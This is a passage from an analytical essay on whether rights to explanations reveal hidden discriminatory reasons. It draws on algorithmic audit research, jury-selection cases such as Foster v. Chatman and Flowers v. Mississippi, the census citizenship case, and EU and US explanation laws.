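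The researchers also found the cause. The algorithm used each patient's predicted cost of care as a measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it didn't use race as an input. An explanation such as "we expect your care to cost little" would have been faithful, but few patients would have seen anything wrong with it, and the bias that the audit revealed could easily have gone unnoticed.

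Zhou and Joachims compared what auditors can learn from explanations with what they can learn from decisions alone. After showing that a racist system could usually produce a respectable reason for a single decision, they imagined that everyone could see all the justifications together. For each justification, they calculated what share of the people it fitted had received the decision it was meant to support. The average share was 62% for the racist system and 67% for the COMPAS predictions. Both figures are low because simple reasons fit many people who got the opposite decision. Zhou and Joachims found no natural cut-off separating a dishonest system from an honest one whose explanations are simplified.

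They then imagined auditors who ignored the official justifications and built their own. In one version, the auditors' justifications could mention race.

| How the system decided | Agreement with decisions, race excluded (%) | Agreement with decisions, race allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS predictions | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| Race alone | 61.7 | 92.3 |
| Perfect foresight | 66.8 | 68.1 |
| At random | 49.8 | 50.3 |

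The racist system's figure rises by about 30 percentage points, and no other system's rises by as much as two. The auditors needed only a list of people and decisions, so this test would work without any right to explanations. But they have to think of testing for race and know everyone's race, and a system that gave race a small weight among many other facts would produce a much smaller jump.

Reading the code would be quicker still for a rule as short as lender B's. But a learned model may have no line about age, only thousands of numbers that together make age matter. Bordt and colleagues note that an examiner with the code and training data could retrain the system and run her own tests, but they think this might be very difficult or even impossible for a system built by a large team. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing code is often not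 enough to show that a system is fair, and often not necessary.

Leaks have exposed hidden reasons too. In 2018, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters, citing unnamed insiders, reported that an experimental Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down CVs that included the word "women's". Amazon had already abandoned the tool. Leaks can also reveal what staff knew, which testing the software cannot, but nobody can count on a leak.

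Kroll and colleagues proposed cryptographic proof as an alternative to publishing code. A lender could use it like this:

1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a string of characters calculated from its rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the lender can't later find a different rule that matches it.
2. The lender applies the rule to Ana's details.
3. It sends her the decision with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to those details, gives that result.
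4. Ana's computer checks the proof against the published string without learning the rule.

Ana would then know that the lender hadn't invented a rule just for her. The lender could also prove to her, without any explanation, that its rule doesn't take age as an input. *ExpProof* applies the same idea to explanations. None of these proofs would rule out the use of a substitute for age, such as whether an applicant draws a pension.

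Several kinds of evidence can therefore reveal a hidden reason without an explanation, but most of them require something the decision-maker controls. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital's records, code inspectors need the code, and a cryptographic proof has to come from the lender. An institution that stays silent when explanations are awkward can withhold this evidence too. The premise about silence therefore supports guaranteed access to some kind of evidence, though not necessarily to explanations.

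### Whether an examiner should ignore the explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are redundant for anyone able to check them. An examiner needs at least query access to the system to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with a decision. With that access, she can test the decisions directly, for example by choosing her own cases and comparing how the system treats older and younger applicants. She would do better to design her own tests, because the explanations come from someone who has no incentive to draw attention to discrimination. "Once we have querying access, the explanations are useless," they write. They admit that researchers still don't know which legally relevant facts an examiner can establish by queries alone.

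This is good advice for an examiner looking for discrimination. But Ana isn't an examiner, and lender B won't let her submit hundreds of imaginary applications. A regulator might have that power, but it can't examine every lender all the time. Letters reach everyone a lender refuses, and some of those people will know someone like Ben and complain. Their complaints can help a regulator decide which lenders to examine.

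Bordt and colleagues' advice also doesn't suit an examiner who wants to know whether the lender is misleading people. If she enters Ana's details with an income of 30,000 and gets another refusal, she has refuted what Ana's letter implied with one query, even if she doesn't yet know that age is the real reason. If she ignores the letters, she may find the age rule but won't find out that the lender has been giving people false reasons.

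Honest explanations can also greatly shorten the search for a hidden reason. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a system is sensitive to a particular fact, such as age. Without explanations, she can test random pairs of cases that differ only in age until she finds a pair that gets two different decisions, which can take a long time.

For a linear model, one counterfactual explanation is enough. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and approves anyone whose total is high enough. Suppose a lender gives three points for every 1,000 of income, subtracts four for every year of age, adds 114 and approves totals of zero or more. Ana earns 28,000 and is 62, so her total is 84 − 248 + 114 = −50. If 1,000 of income and one year of age count as equal distances, the smallest change that would get her a loan is raising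 her income to 34,000 and lowering her age to 54.

In general, if x is the list of facts about an applicant, w the list of weights and s the total, the nearest case on the border between refusal and approval is

x′ = x − (s / |w|²) w,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Each fact changes in proportion to its weight. Ana's income goes up by six and her age goes down by eight, the same proportion as three to four. If age had a weight of zero, it wouldn't change at all. The auditor therefore only has to look at whether the explanation changes Ana's age.

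This works only if the auditor knows that the model is linear and the explanation gives the smallest change of any kind. Ordinary refusal letters instead suggest changes the applicant can make. This lender could truthfully tell Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 45,000, and she would learn nothing about age. The result also doesn't carry over to lender B, whose rule isn't linear. If the auditor asked B about a 40-year-old who earns 15,000, the nearest approved case would have a higher income and the same age.

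Another type of explanation, called an anchor, describes a group of similar cases that get the same decision. "We refuse people like you who earn between 20,000 and 28,000" is an anchor. An auditor looking for a minimum income already knows from Ana's refusal that it is above 28,000, so this anchor adds nothing. Yadav and colleagues prove that anchors give an auditor essentially no help in the worst case. Typical anchors were much more useful in their experiments. With US census records, these anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn the model to a given accuracy.

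Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, which reach a decision by asking a series of questions. The explanation lists the questions that the tree asked about a case. If the fact the auditor cares about isn't on the list, she changes one of the answers to explore another branch. At worst, she may need about as many queries as the tree has nodes (its questions and endpoints), but the average was far lower. These results are for trees up to 15 levels deep:

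| Data | Fact the auditor tested | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit defaults | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | Type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All these savings assume that the system's owner tells the truth. If the owner answers every query from a different model, no auditor can detect this from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. A commitment like the one Kroll and colleagues describe could serve a similar purpose, provided the owner also had to prove that it used the same model for real customers.

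If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to use queries to check the explanations. Yadav and colleagues' formula implies that she needs about 18,400 cases to check an anchor's stated accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. With random testing, she needs only about 300 pairs to find, with the same confidence, an age effect that appears in 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without anchors if the owner is likely to lie, which is close to Bordt and colleagues' advice.

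False counterfactuals can be easier to expose. If the lender claims that the smallest change that would get Ana approved is a rise in income to 45,000, the auditor can enter an income of 34,000 and an age of 54 and get an approval, which disproves the claim because that case is closer to Ana's. But the auditor may have to try many cases before she finds a closer one that is approved, and for some kinds of model the search can be very hard.

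### Better cover stories

A duty to explain could make deception worse. Lender B could no longer tell its older applicants that it doesn't discuss individual cases. If it still wouldn't admit to the age rule, it would have to give them a false reason. It would get better at this with practice. Its lawyers could approve a list of safe reasons, and software could choose the one least likely to draw a complaint from each applicant.

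Bordt and colleagues warn that explanations may, at worst, persuade people that a decision was objective or justified when it wasn't. Vredenburgh takes seriously the worry that simplified explanations could give people an illusion of understanding and leave decision-makers more room to be unfair. If lender B had said nothing, Ana might at least have stayed suspicious.

This objection is more serious if nobody compares the letters, because Ana may well then be worse off with a letter than without one. But if someone compares them, each new letter makes the cover story harder to maintain. Lender B can blame Ana's income, but it needs a different reason for a 62-year-old who earns 100,000, and both reasons will also fit some younger people who got loans. It could start refusing everyone who earns less than 30,000, so that cases like Ben's no longer contradict Ana's letter, but it would then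 lose customers it wants, like Ben.

A duty to explain is much more useful if the reasons must be specific and someone has the job of comparing them with the decisions. That job requires collecting explanation letters and reduces applicants' privacy, which is a reason against relying on explanations when other kinds of audit are available.

### Where only an explanation would do

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They think the most plausible versions of the right are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or worse than other ways of achieving the same aims. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

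They are right that explanations often aren't necessary. Researchers and reporters uncovered the employers' use of names, the hospital algorithm's use of cost and the Amazon tool's treatment of women without relying on explanations to the people affected. So the claim that real reasons stay hidden without explanations is false as a general rule. The claim about rarity is harder to judge, because nobody can count the unjustified decisions that only an explanation would have exposed if no explanation was given.

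One-off decisions are the most likely examples. A small firm that hires one person a year produces no useful statistics, may have no software to query and would probably notice a batch of invented CVs, so an explanation may be the only evidence a rejected candidate can get. But the explanation is very hard to check, because there are no similar decisions to compare it with. The candidate could catch the firm out if it got a fact about her wrong, for example by saying she lacked a licence she has. If the firm used a true fact about her as its excuse, she would be in Ana's position, with no hope of finding someone like Ben to compare herself with.

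A large lender makes thousands of decisions, so outsiders with access to them can test its explanations properly. With the same access, they could often find the age rule without reading any letters. They would still need the letters to show that the lender had misled people, and Ana would need hers to know what to dispute. But if the law guaranteed her an explanation and gave nobody access to other decisions, she would still have no way to check it.

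## What legal duties to give reasons have brought to light

A lawyer in an American trial can remove some people from the jury by a peremptory challenge, or strike, which traditionally needed no reason. Since 1986, a prosecutor whose strikes look racially motivated has had to give a reason for them. Lawyers and researchers have followed the results for 40 years, so jury selection is a good test of the argument for guaranteed explanations.

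### Strikes without reasons

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) recounts how jury strikes worked before the duty to give reasons for them existed. In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), the prosecutor had struck all six qualified Black jurors from a Black defendant's trial. The defendant also presented evidence that no Black person had served on a jury in the county for more than a decade. The Court still ruled against him, because it required a defendant to show that prosecutors kept Black people off juries in case after case, not only in his own trial.

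Even without hearing prosecutors' reasons, people could see that they were excluding jurors by race. In 1961, the US Commission on Civil Rights had already called such exclusion "widespread" and "deeply entrenched". But defendants had no practical way to prove that race explained a particular strike.

*Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) gave them one, in three steps:

1. The defendant points to circumstances suggesting that the prosecutor struck a juror because of race.
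2. The prosecutor gives a reason that has nothing to do with race.
3. The judge decides whether that was the real reason or a pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one.

*Batson* also stopped requiring defendants to offer proof from earlier trials, so the duty to explain is not solely responsible for what came to light afterwards. The duty applies only after the defendant has shown grounds for suspicion.

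Justice Thurgood Marshall supported the decision but predicted that prosecutors would easily find acceptable reasons and that judges would struggle to tell whether those reasons were genuine. He wanted to abolish peremptory challenges. *Peremptory Challenges in Kansas* (Semel, 2024), a report for defence lawyers, describes how the Supreme Court later made the second step even easier to satisfy. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor had struck a Black man because his long hair, moustache and beard looked suspicious. The Court held that even a silly or superstitious reason is enough at the second step. The judge can still disbelieve the reason at the third step, but needs some basis for doing so.

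### The prosecutors' file on Timothy Foster's jury

In 1987, a Georgia court tried Timothy Foster, who is Black, for murder. The prosecutors struck all four remaining Black prospective jurors. When Foster's lawyers objected, the lead prosecutor, Stephen Lanier, gave 11 reasons for striking Marilyn Garrett and eight for striking Eddie Hood. The trial judge believed him. An all-white jury sentenced Foster to death, and Georgia's Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

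Chief Justice Roberts (2016), in *Foster v. Chatman*, conceded that Lanier's reasons for striking Garrett seemed "reasonable enough" on their face. He then checked them against the trial transcripts and against the white jurors the prosecution had accepted.

| Juror struck | Lanier's reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Garrett | She was divorced | He accepted three of the four divorced white jurors |
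| Garrett | At 34, she was too young | He accepted eight white jurors under 36 |
| Garrett | She said she didn't know the victim's neighbourhood, but had gone to school nearby | He accepted a white juror who gave almost the same answer and lived within half a mile of the murder scene |
| Hood | His son was about the defendant's age | He accepted white jurors with sons aged 17 and 20 |
| Hood | His wife worked at a hospital for mentally ill people | He accepted a white juror who had worked there herself |
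| Both | The defence hadn't asked them about insanity or publicity | The transcripts contain the questions and their answers |

The white jurors in this table serve as comparisons, as Ben's loan did. Foster's lawyers could have made most of these comparisons in 1987, using questionnaires and transcripts from the trial. But the judge accepted an exception that let one of the reasons stand. Hood's son had been convicted of theft for stealing hubcaps from a car in a mall parking lot, which Lanier called "basically the same thing" as the charge against Foster.

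Lanier's main reason for striking Hood also changed. Before the trial, he said Hood's son was his only concern. When Foster asked for a new trial, Lanier said the "bottom line" was Hood's membership in the Church of Christ, whose members he thought were reluctant to impose the death penalty. He added that the court had excused three white members of that church because they opposed the death penalty. In fact, it had excused one because she was pregnant, another because her answers were too confused to interpret, and the third because she had already made up her mind about Foster's guilt.

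Nineteen years after the trial, Foster's lawyers obtained the prosecutors' notes through a request under Georgia's open records law, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Foster v. Chatman*. On four copies of the list of potential jurors, someone had highlighted the Black jurors' names in green. A handwritten page headed "definite NO's" listed six people, and the first five were the five qualified Black jurors, including Garrett.

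That page contradicted what Lanier had told the trial court in writing. He had claimed that Garrett was merely "questionable", and that he decided to strike her instead of a white woman only on the morning of jury selection, when the court excused another Black juror and left him with a spare strike. The State conceded that one of the two prosecutors had written the list. It argued that Lanier had misspoken, but Roberts pointed out that his account filled three single-spaced pages of a brief.

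The notes are much better evidence of a lie than the comparisons. A prosecutor who had persuaded himself that he was being fair might well apply his standards unevenly without noticing. It is harder to believe that Lanier had forgotten whom his office had planned to strike. The State gave the Supreme Court another explanation, that the prosecutors had tracked race only to defend themselves against *Batson* objections. Nobody had suggested this in almost 30 years of litigation, and it doesn't explain why every qualified Black juror was a "definite NO".

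Some of the notes were weaker evidence because nobody could identify who wrote them. Both prosecutors denied marking the lists in green, and neither testified about the notes. Roberts gave less weight to documents of uncertain origin but refused to ignore the file.

The file would have been strong evidence of discrimination even if Lanier had never given a reason. It could also show that he had misled the court, but only because *Batson* had required him to state his reasons in 1987. Foster got the file through a right to see public records, which was separate from the duty to explain. Without that right, he would have had only the comparisons, which the Georgia courts had found unpersuasive.

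### Six juries for Curtis Flowers

The same Mississippi prosecutor tried Curtis Flowers, who is Black, six times for murders at a furniture store. At the third trial, the prosecutor used all 15 of his strikes to remove Black jurors. Of the 44 people left to choose from, 16 were Black. If he had picked 15 of them at random, the chance that all 15 would be Black was about one in 14 billion.

That pattern rules out luck even without a stated reason, but it doesn't rule out every innocent cause. The trials drew on a small community, and a prosecutor who struck everyone with ties to Flowers's family might in good faith have struck mostly Black people. Requiring a reason makes the prosecutor name the innocent cause, which a court can then test.

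At the sixth trial, the prosecutor struck five of the six Black jurors. He said he had removed one of them, Carolyn Wright, partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Walmart as Flowers's father. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Wright had some connection to 34 people in the case. The prosecutor accepted three white jurors who knew 31, 27 and 18 of those people, and he did not ask them individual questions about these connections. One of the three had also served members of Flowers's family at a bank.

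The prosecutor asked the five Black jurors he struck a total of 145 questions, and the 11 white jurors who served a total of 12. The Court reasoned that a prosecutor who wants to discriminate can find a respectable reason to reject someone by questioning them long enough, and that nobody can show the same reason applies to the others if he doesn't question them. A lender could do something similar by asking only its older applicants for ten years of bank statements. It would have more reasons to refuse Ana, and too little information about Ben to compare the two.

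Several of the prosecutor's statements were also wrong. He said that Wright had worked with Flowers's sister, that another juror was Flowers's aunt, and that a third had tried to hide a lawsuit. The Court accepted that lawyers make honest mistakes in hurried hearings, but thought a series of mistakes was telling when other evidence also suggested discrimination. It didn't say that any one kind of evidence would have been enough. Together, the history of strikes, the questions and the comparison with white jurors persuaded seven of the nine justices that the prosecutor struck Wright in substantial part because of race.

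### How rarely objections succeed

*Foster* and *Flowers* are unusual, because reviewing courts seldom uphold objections to prosecutors' strikes. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (Semel, Downard and colleagues, 2020) examined 683 decisions on such objections by California's Courts of Appeal between 2006 and 2018. The courts found an error in 18 of them, or 2.6%. California's Supreme Court found a violation in three of 142 cases over 30 years. The report also cites a study of 184 federal cases from 2002 to 2006, in which reviewing courts found violations in 12.3%.

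An association of Los Angeles prosecutors disputed the California findings, Law360 reported. It said the appeals covered less than 1% of the state's jury trials in those years, and that the appeal courts had mostly sided with prosecutors. The small share is a good reason not to treat the appeals as typical. They also leave out most objections that succeeded at trial, since a defendant has no reason to appeal those.

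The second point depends on how good the courts are at recognising a pretext. They would find an error in 2.6% of appeals if 2.6% of the reasons were pretexts and they caught them all, or if 26% were pretexts and they caught one in ten. We therefore can't infer from the figure how often prosecutors lied.

Some evidence suggests that California's courts missed many discriminatory strikes. When federal judges in the Ninth Circuit later reviewed California cases, they ruled for the defendant 15% of the time, although the law required them to defer more to the original decision. Those cases may have been stronger than average. But *Whitewashing the Jury Box* also found that California's Supreme Court had never used a comparison between jurors to expose discrimination, and that it allowed judges to uphold a strike for reasons the prosecutor could have given but didn't. Such reasons can show that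 a strike was justifiable, but *Batson* requires courts to determine why the prosecutor actually made it.

Prosecutors had also learned which reasons were safe to give. Training manuals from California district attorneys' offices contained long lists of reasons that courts had already approved. In the appeals, the most common reasons concerned a juror's demeanour, such as frowning or slouching, which courts can seldom check against a written transcript. Critics of a duty to explain would expect cover stories to improve in this way.

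Many of the false reasons may not have been lies. In a 2007 experiment that Semel describes, Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to decide which jurors to strike. They struck a juror significantly more often when the profile described a Black person than when an otherwise identical profile described a white one. Only 7% of the college students, 6% of the law students and 8% of the lawyers said that race had influenced them. Some were probably protecting their reputations, but Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no reputation at stake and denied the influence of position just as confidently. *Batson* can't do much about a prosecutor who sincerely believes a false reason, because it prohibits only purposeful discrimination.

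### Rules that no longer require proof of intent

Washington State's Supreme Court responded in 2018 with General Rule 37. Under the text published by the Washington Courts, a judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer "could view race or ethnicity as a factor". The judge doesn't have to find that anyone discriminated on purpose, and the imagined observer knows that unconscious bias has unfairly kept people off juries. In *State v. Bell*, the Washington Supreme Court held that appeal courts should decide this question afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge.

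The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3070* (2020) states that requiring proof of intentional bias had made the old procedure ineffective. The new law has applied to criminal trials since 2022 and works as follows:

- A lawyer must give reasons after any objection, without the other side first having to show grounds for suspicion.
- The judge may consider only the reasons the lawyer actually gave.
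- The objection succeeds if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would see race, or another protected characteristic, as a factor in the strike. This means more than a mere possibility but less than "more likely than not".
- Some reasons are presumptively invalid, including distrust of the police, the juror's neighbourhood, and any reason that applies equally to a juror from another group whom the lawyer didn't strike.

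The last of these would have helped Foster a great deal, because Lanier would have had to overcome a presumption against him whenever a reason he gave applied equally to a white juror he had accepted.

California also tries to stop lawyers from relying on reasons that nobody can check. If a lawyer says that a juror was inattentive or had a bad attitude, the judge or the opposing lawyer must have noticed it too. In July 2026, California's Supreme Court interpreted this part of the law for the first time, in *People v. SanMiguel*. According to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court interprets Justice Liu-influenced statute to prevent discriminatory jury selection* (2026), the court held that the lawyer must also explain what the behaviour suggests about how the person would serve as a juror. Even then, the judge can uphold the objection because of other circumstances.

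These reforms strengthen the right to an explanation, but courts applying them no longer have to decide whether the explanation is a lie. A prosecutor who strikes a Black woman from a jury because she distrusts the police may be giving the true reason and still have the strike disallowed. That makes sense if the aim is fair juries, since people who have had bad experiences with the police are disproportionately Black and excluding them does the same harm whatever the prosecutor believed. But it means that a successful objection in Washington or California no longer shows that anyone gave a false reason.

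### The citizenship question

Government agencies have a broader duty to explain themselves. In 2018, Wilbur Ross, the US commerce secretary, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice had asked for the information to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. New York and other states sued.

Courts normally judge an agency's decision by its administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. Here, the government added a memo in which Ross admitted that he had started considering the question soon after taking office. It later added more than 12,000 pages of other documents, which showed that his staff had looked for another department to request the question and had approached immigration officials before the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers. Nothing in those documents suggested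 that Ross had been thinking about voting rights when he first considered the question.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could reasonably have added a citizenship question to the 2020 census for the reason he gave. But it sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because that reason appeared contrived. The government then dropped the question.

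Lender B's manager used a similar defence when he told Ana that people with her income are poor risks anyway. The Court accepted that such a reason might justify the decision but did not accept it as a substitute for the real one. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. As in Foster's case, the challengers had a stated reason to refute, and internal documents showed that it was false, though they never established Ross's real reason.

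### Facebook's explanations of its advertisements

People had to give reasons in jury selection and the census case, but Facebook chose to offer its users a button that explains why they are seeing an advertisement. Athanasios Andreou, Oana Goga and colleagues tested these explanations in 2018. They built a browser extension that collected the advertisements volunteers saw, along with Facebook's explanations. They also placed their own advertisements, chose which characteristics to target, and compared those characteristics with the explanations Facebook gave to the people who saw the advertisements.

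An explanation revealed at most one of the characteristics that an advertiser had selected from Facebook's list. If the advertiser had selected several, Facebook tended to name a common one. An advertiser could therefore hide that it wanted to reach a small and sensitive group by adding a characteristic that most people share. Explanations also sometimes suggested that an advertiser might have selected characteristics that it hadn't.

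This is the planted-hint method applied to a company. Andreou and colleagues needed Facebook's explanations, but not its cooperation or its code. If Facebook had removed the button, researchers could still have studied how it targets advertisements, but not whether it was misinforming people about the targeting.

The study shows that misleading explanations can come to light even where people have no right to them, since Facebook gave its explanations voluntarily and outsiders still caught the problem. Voluntary explanations are a weak foundation for accountability, though, because a company can withdraw them as soon as the results become embarrassing. A lender's explanations would also be harder to test, because few outsiders can put their own cases through a lender's system as easily as anyone can buy an advertisement.

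### Rights to explanations of automated decisions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by computers alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows them only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's consent, and generally lets that person demand human review and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

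In February 2025, the same court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

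That last suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, which could be true of Ana's income and still leave out her age.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can therefore examine the method even if the customer can't.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 provides a further right, which depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output.

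American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either send the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must be specific, and under the regulation's official commentary, they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle applicants.

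| Law | Who can get an explanation | What it must contain | Must it be true of the decision? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | People subject to serious, fully automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Yes, it must describe the method actually applied | Data protection authorities and courts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider that a serious decision based on a listed high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | It must be "clear and meaningful"; the article doesn't mention accuracy | Regulators and courts |
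| US Regulation B | People whom a lender refuses credit | The specific principal reasons | Yes, it must accurately describe the factors considered | Regulators and courts |

Regulation B suits Ana better than *Batson* would. She wouldn't have to prove that anyone had lied, because the regulation concerns whether the reasons are accurate. The letters from lenders B, C and D would all fall short of it, even though C's staff believed theirs. The regulation also forbids a scoring system from counting age against an applicant of 62, which gives a lender like B a strong motive to hide its rule.

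But none of these laws entitles Ana to see Ben's application. An American regulator could examine both applications, since lenders must generally keep records of consumer applications for 25 months. If Ana sued, she could ask the court to order the lender to produce its decisions about other people, but she would first need some reason to doubt the letter.
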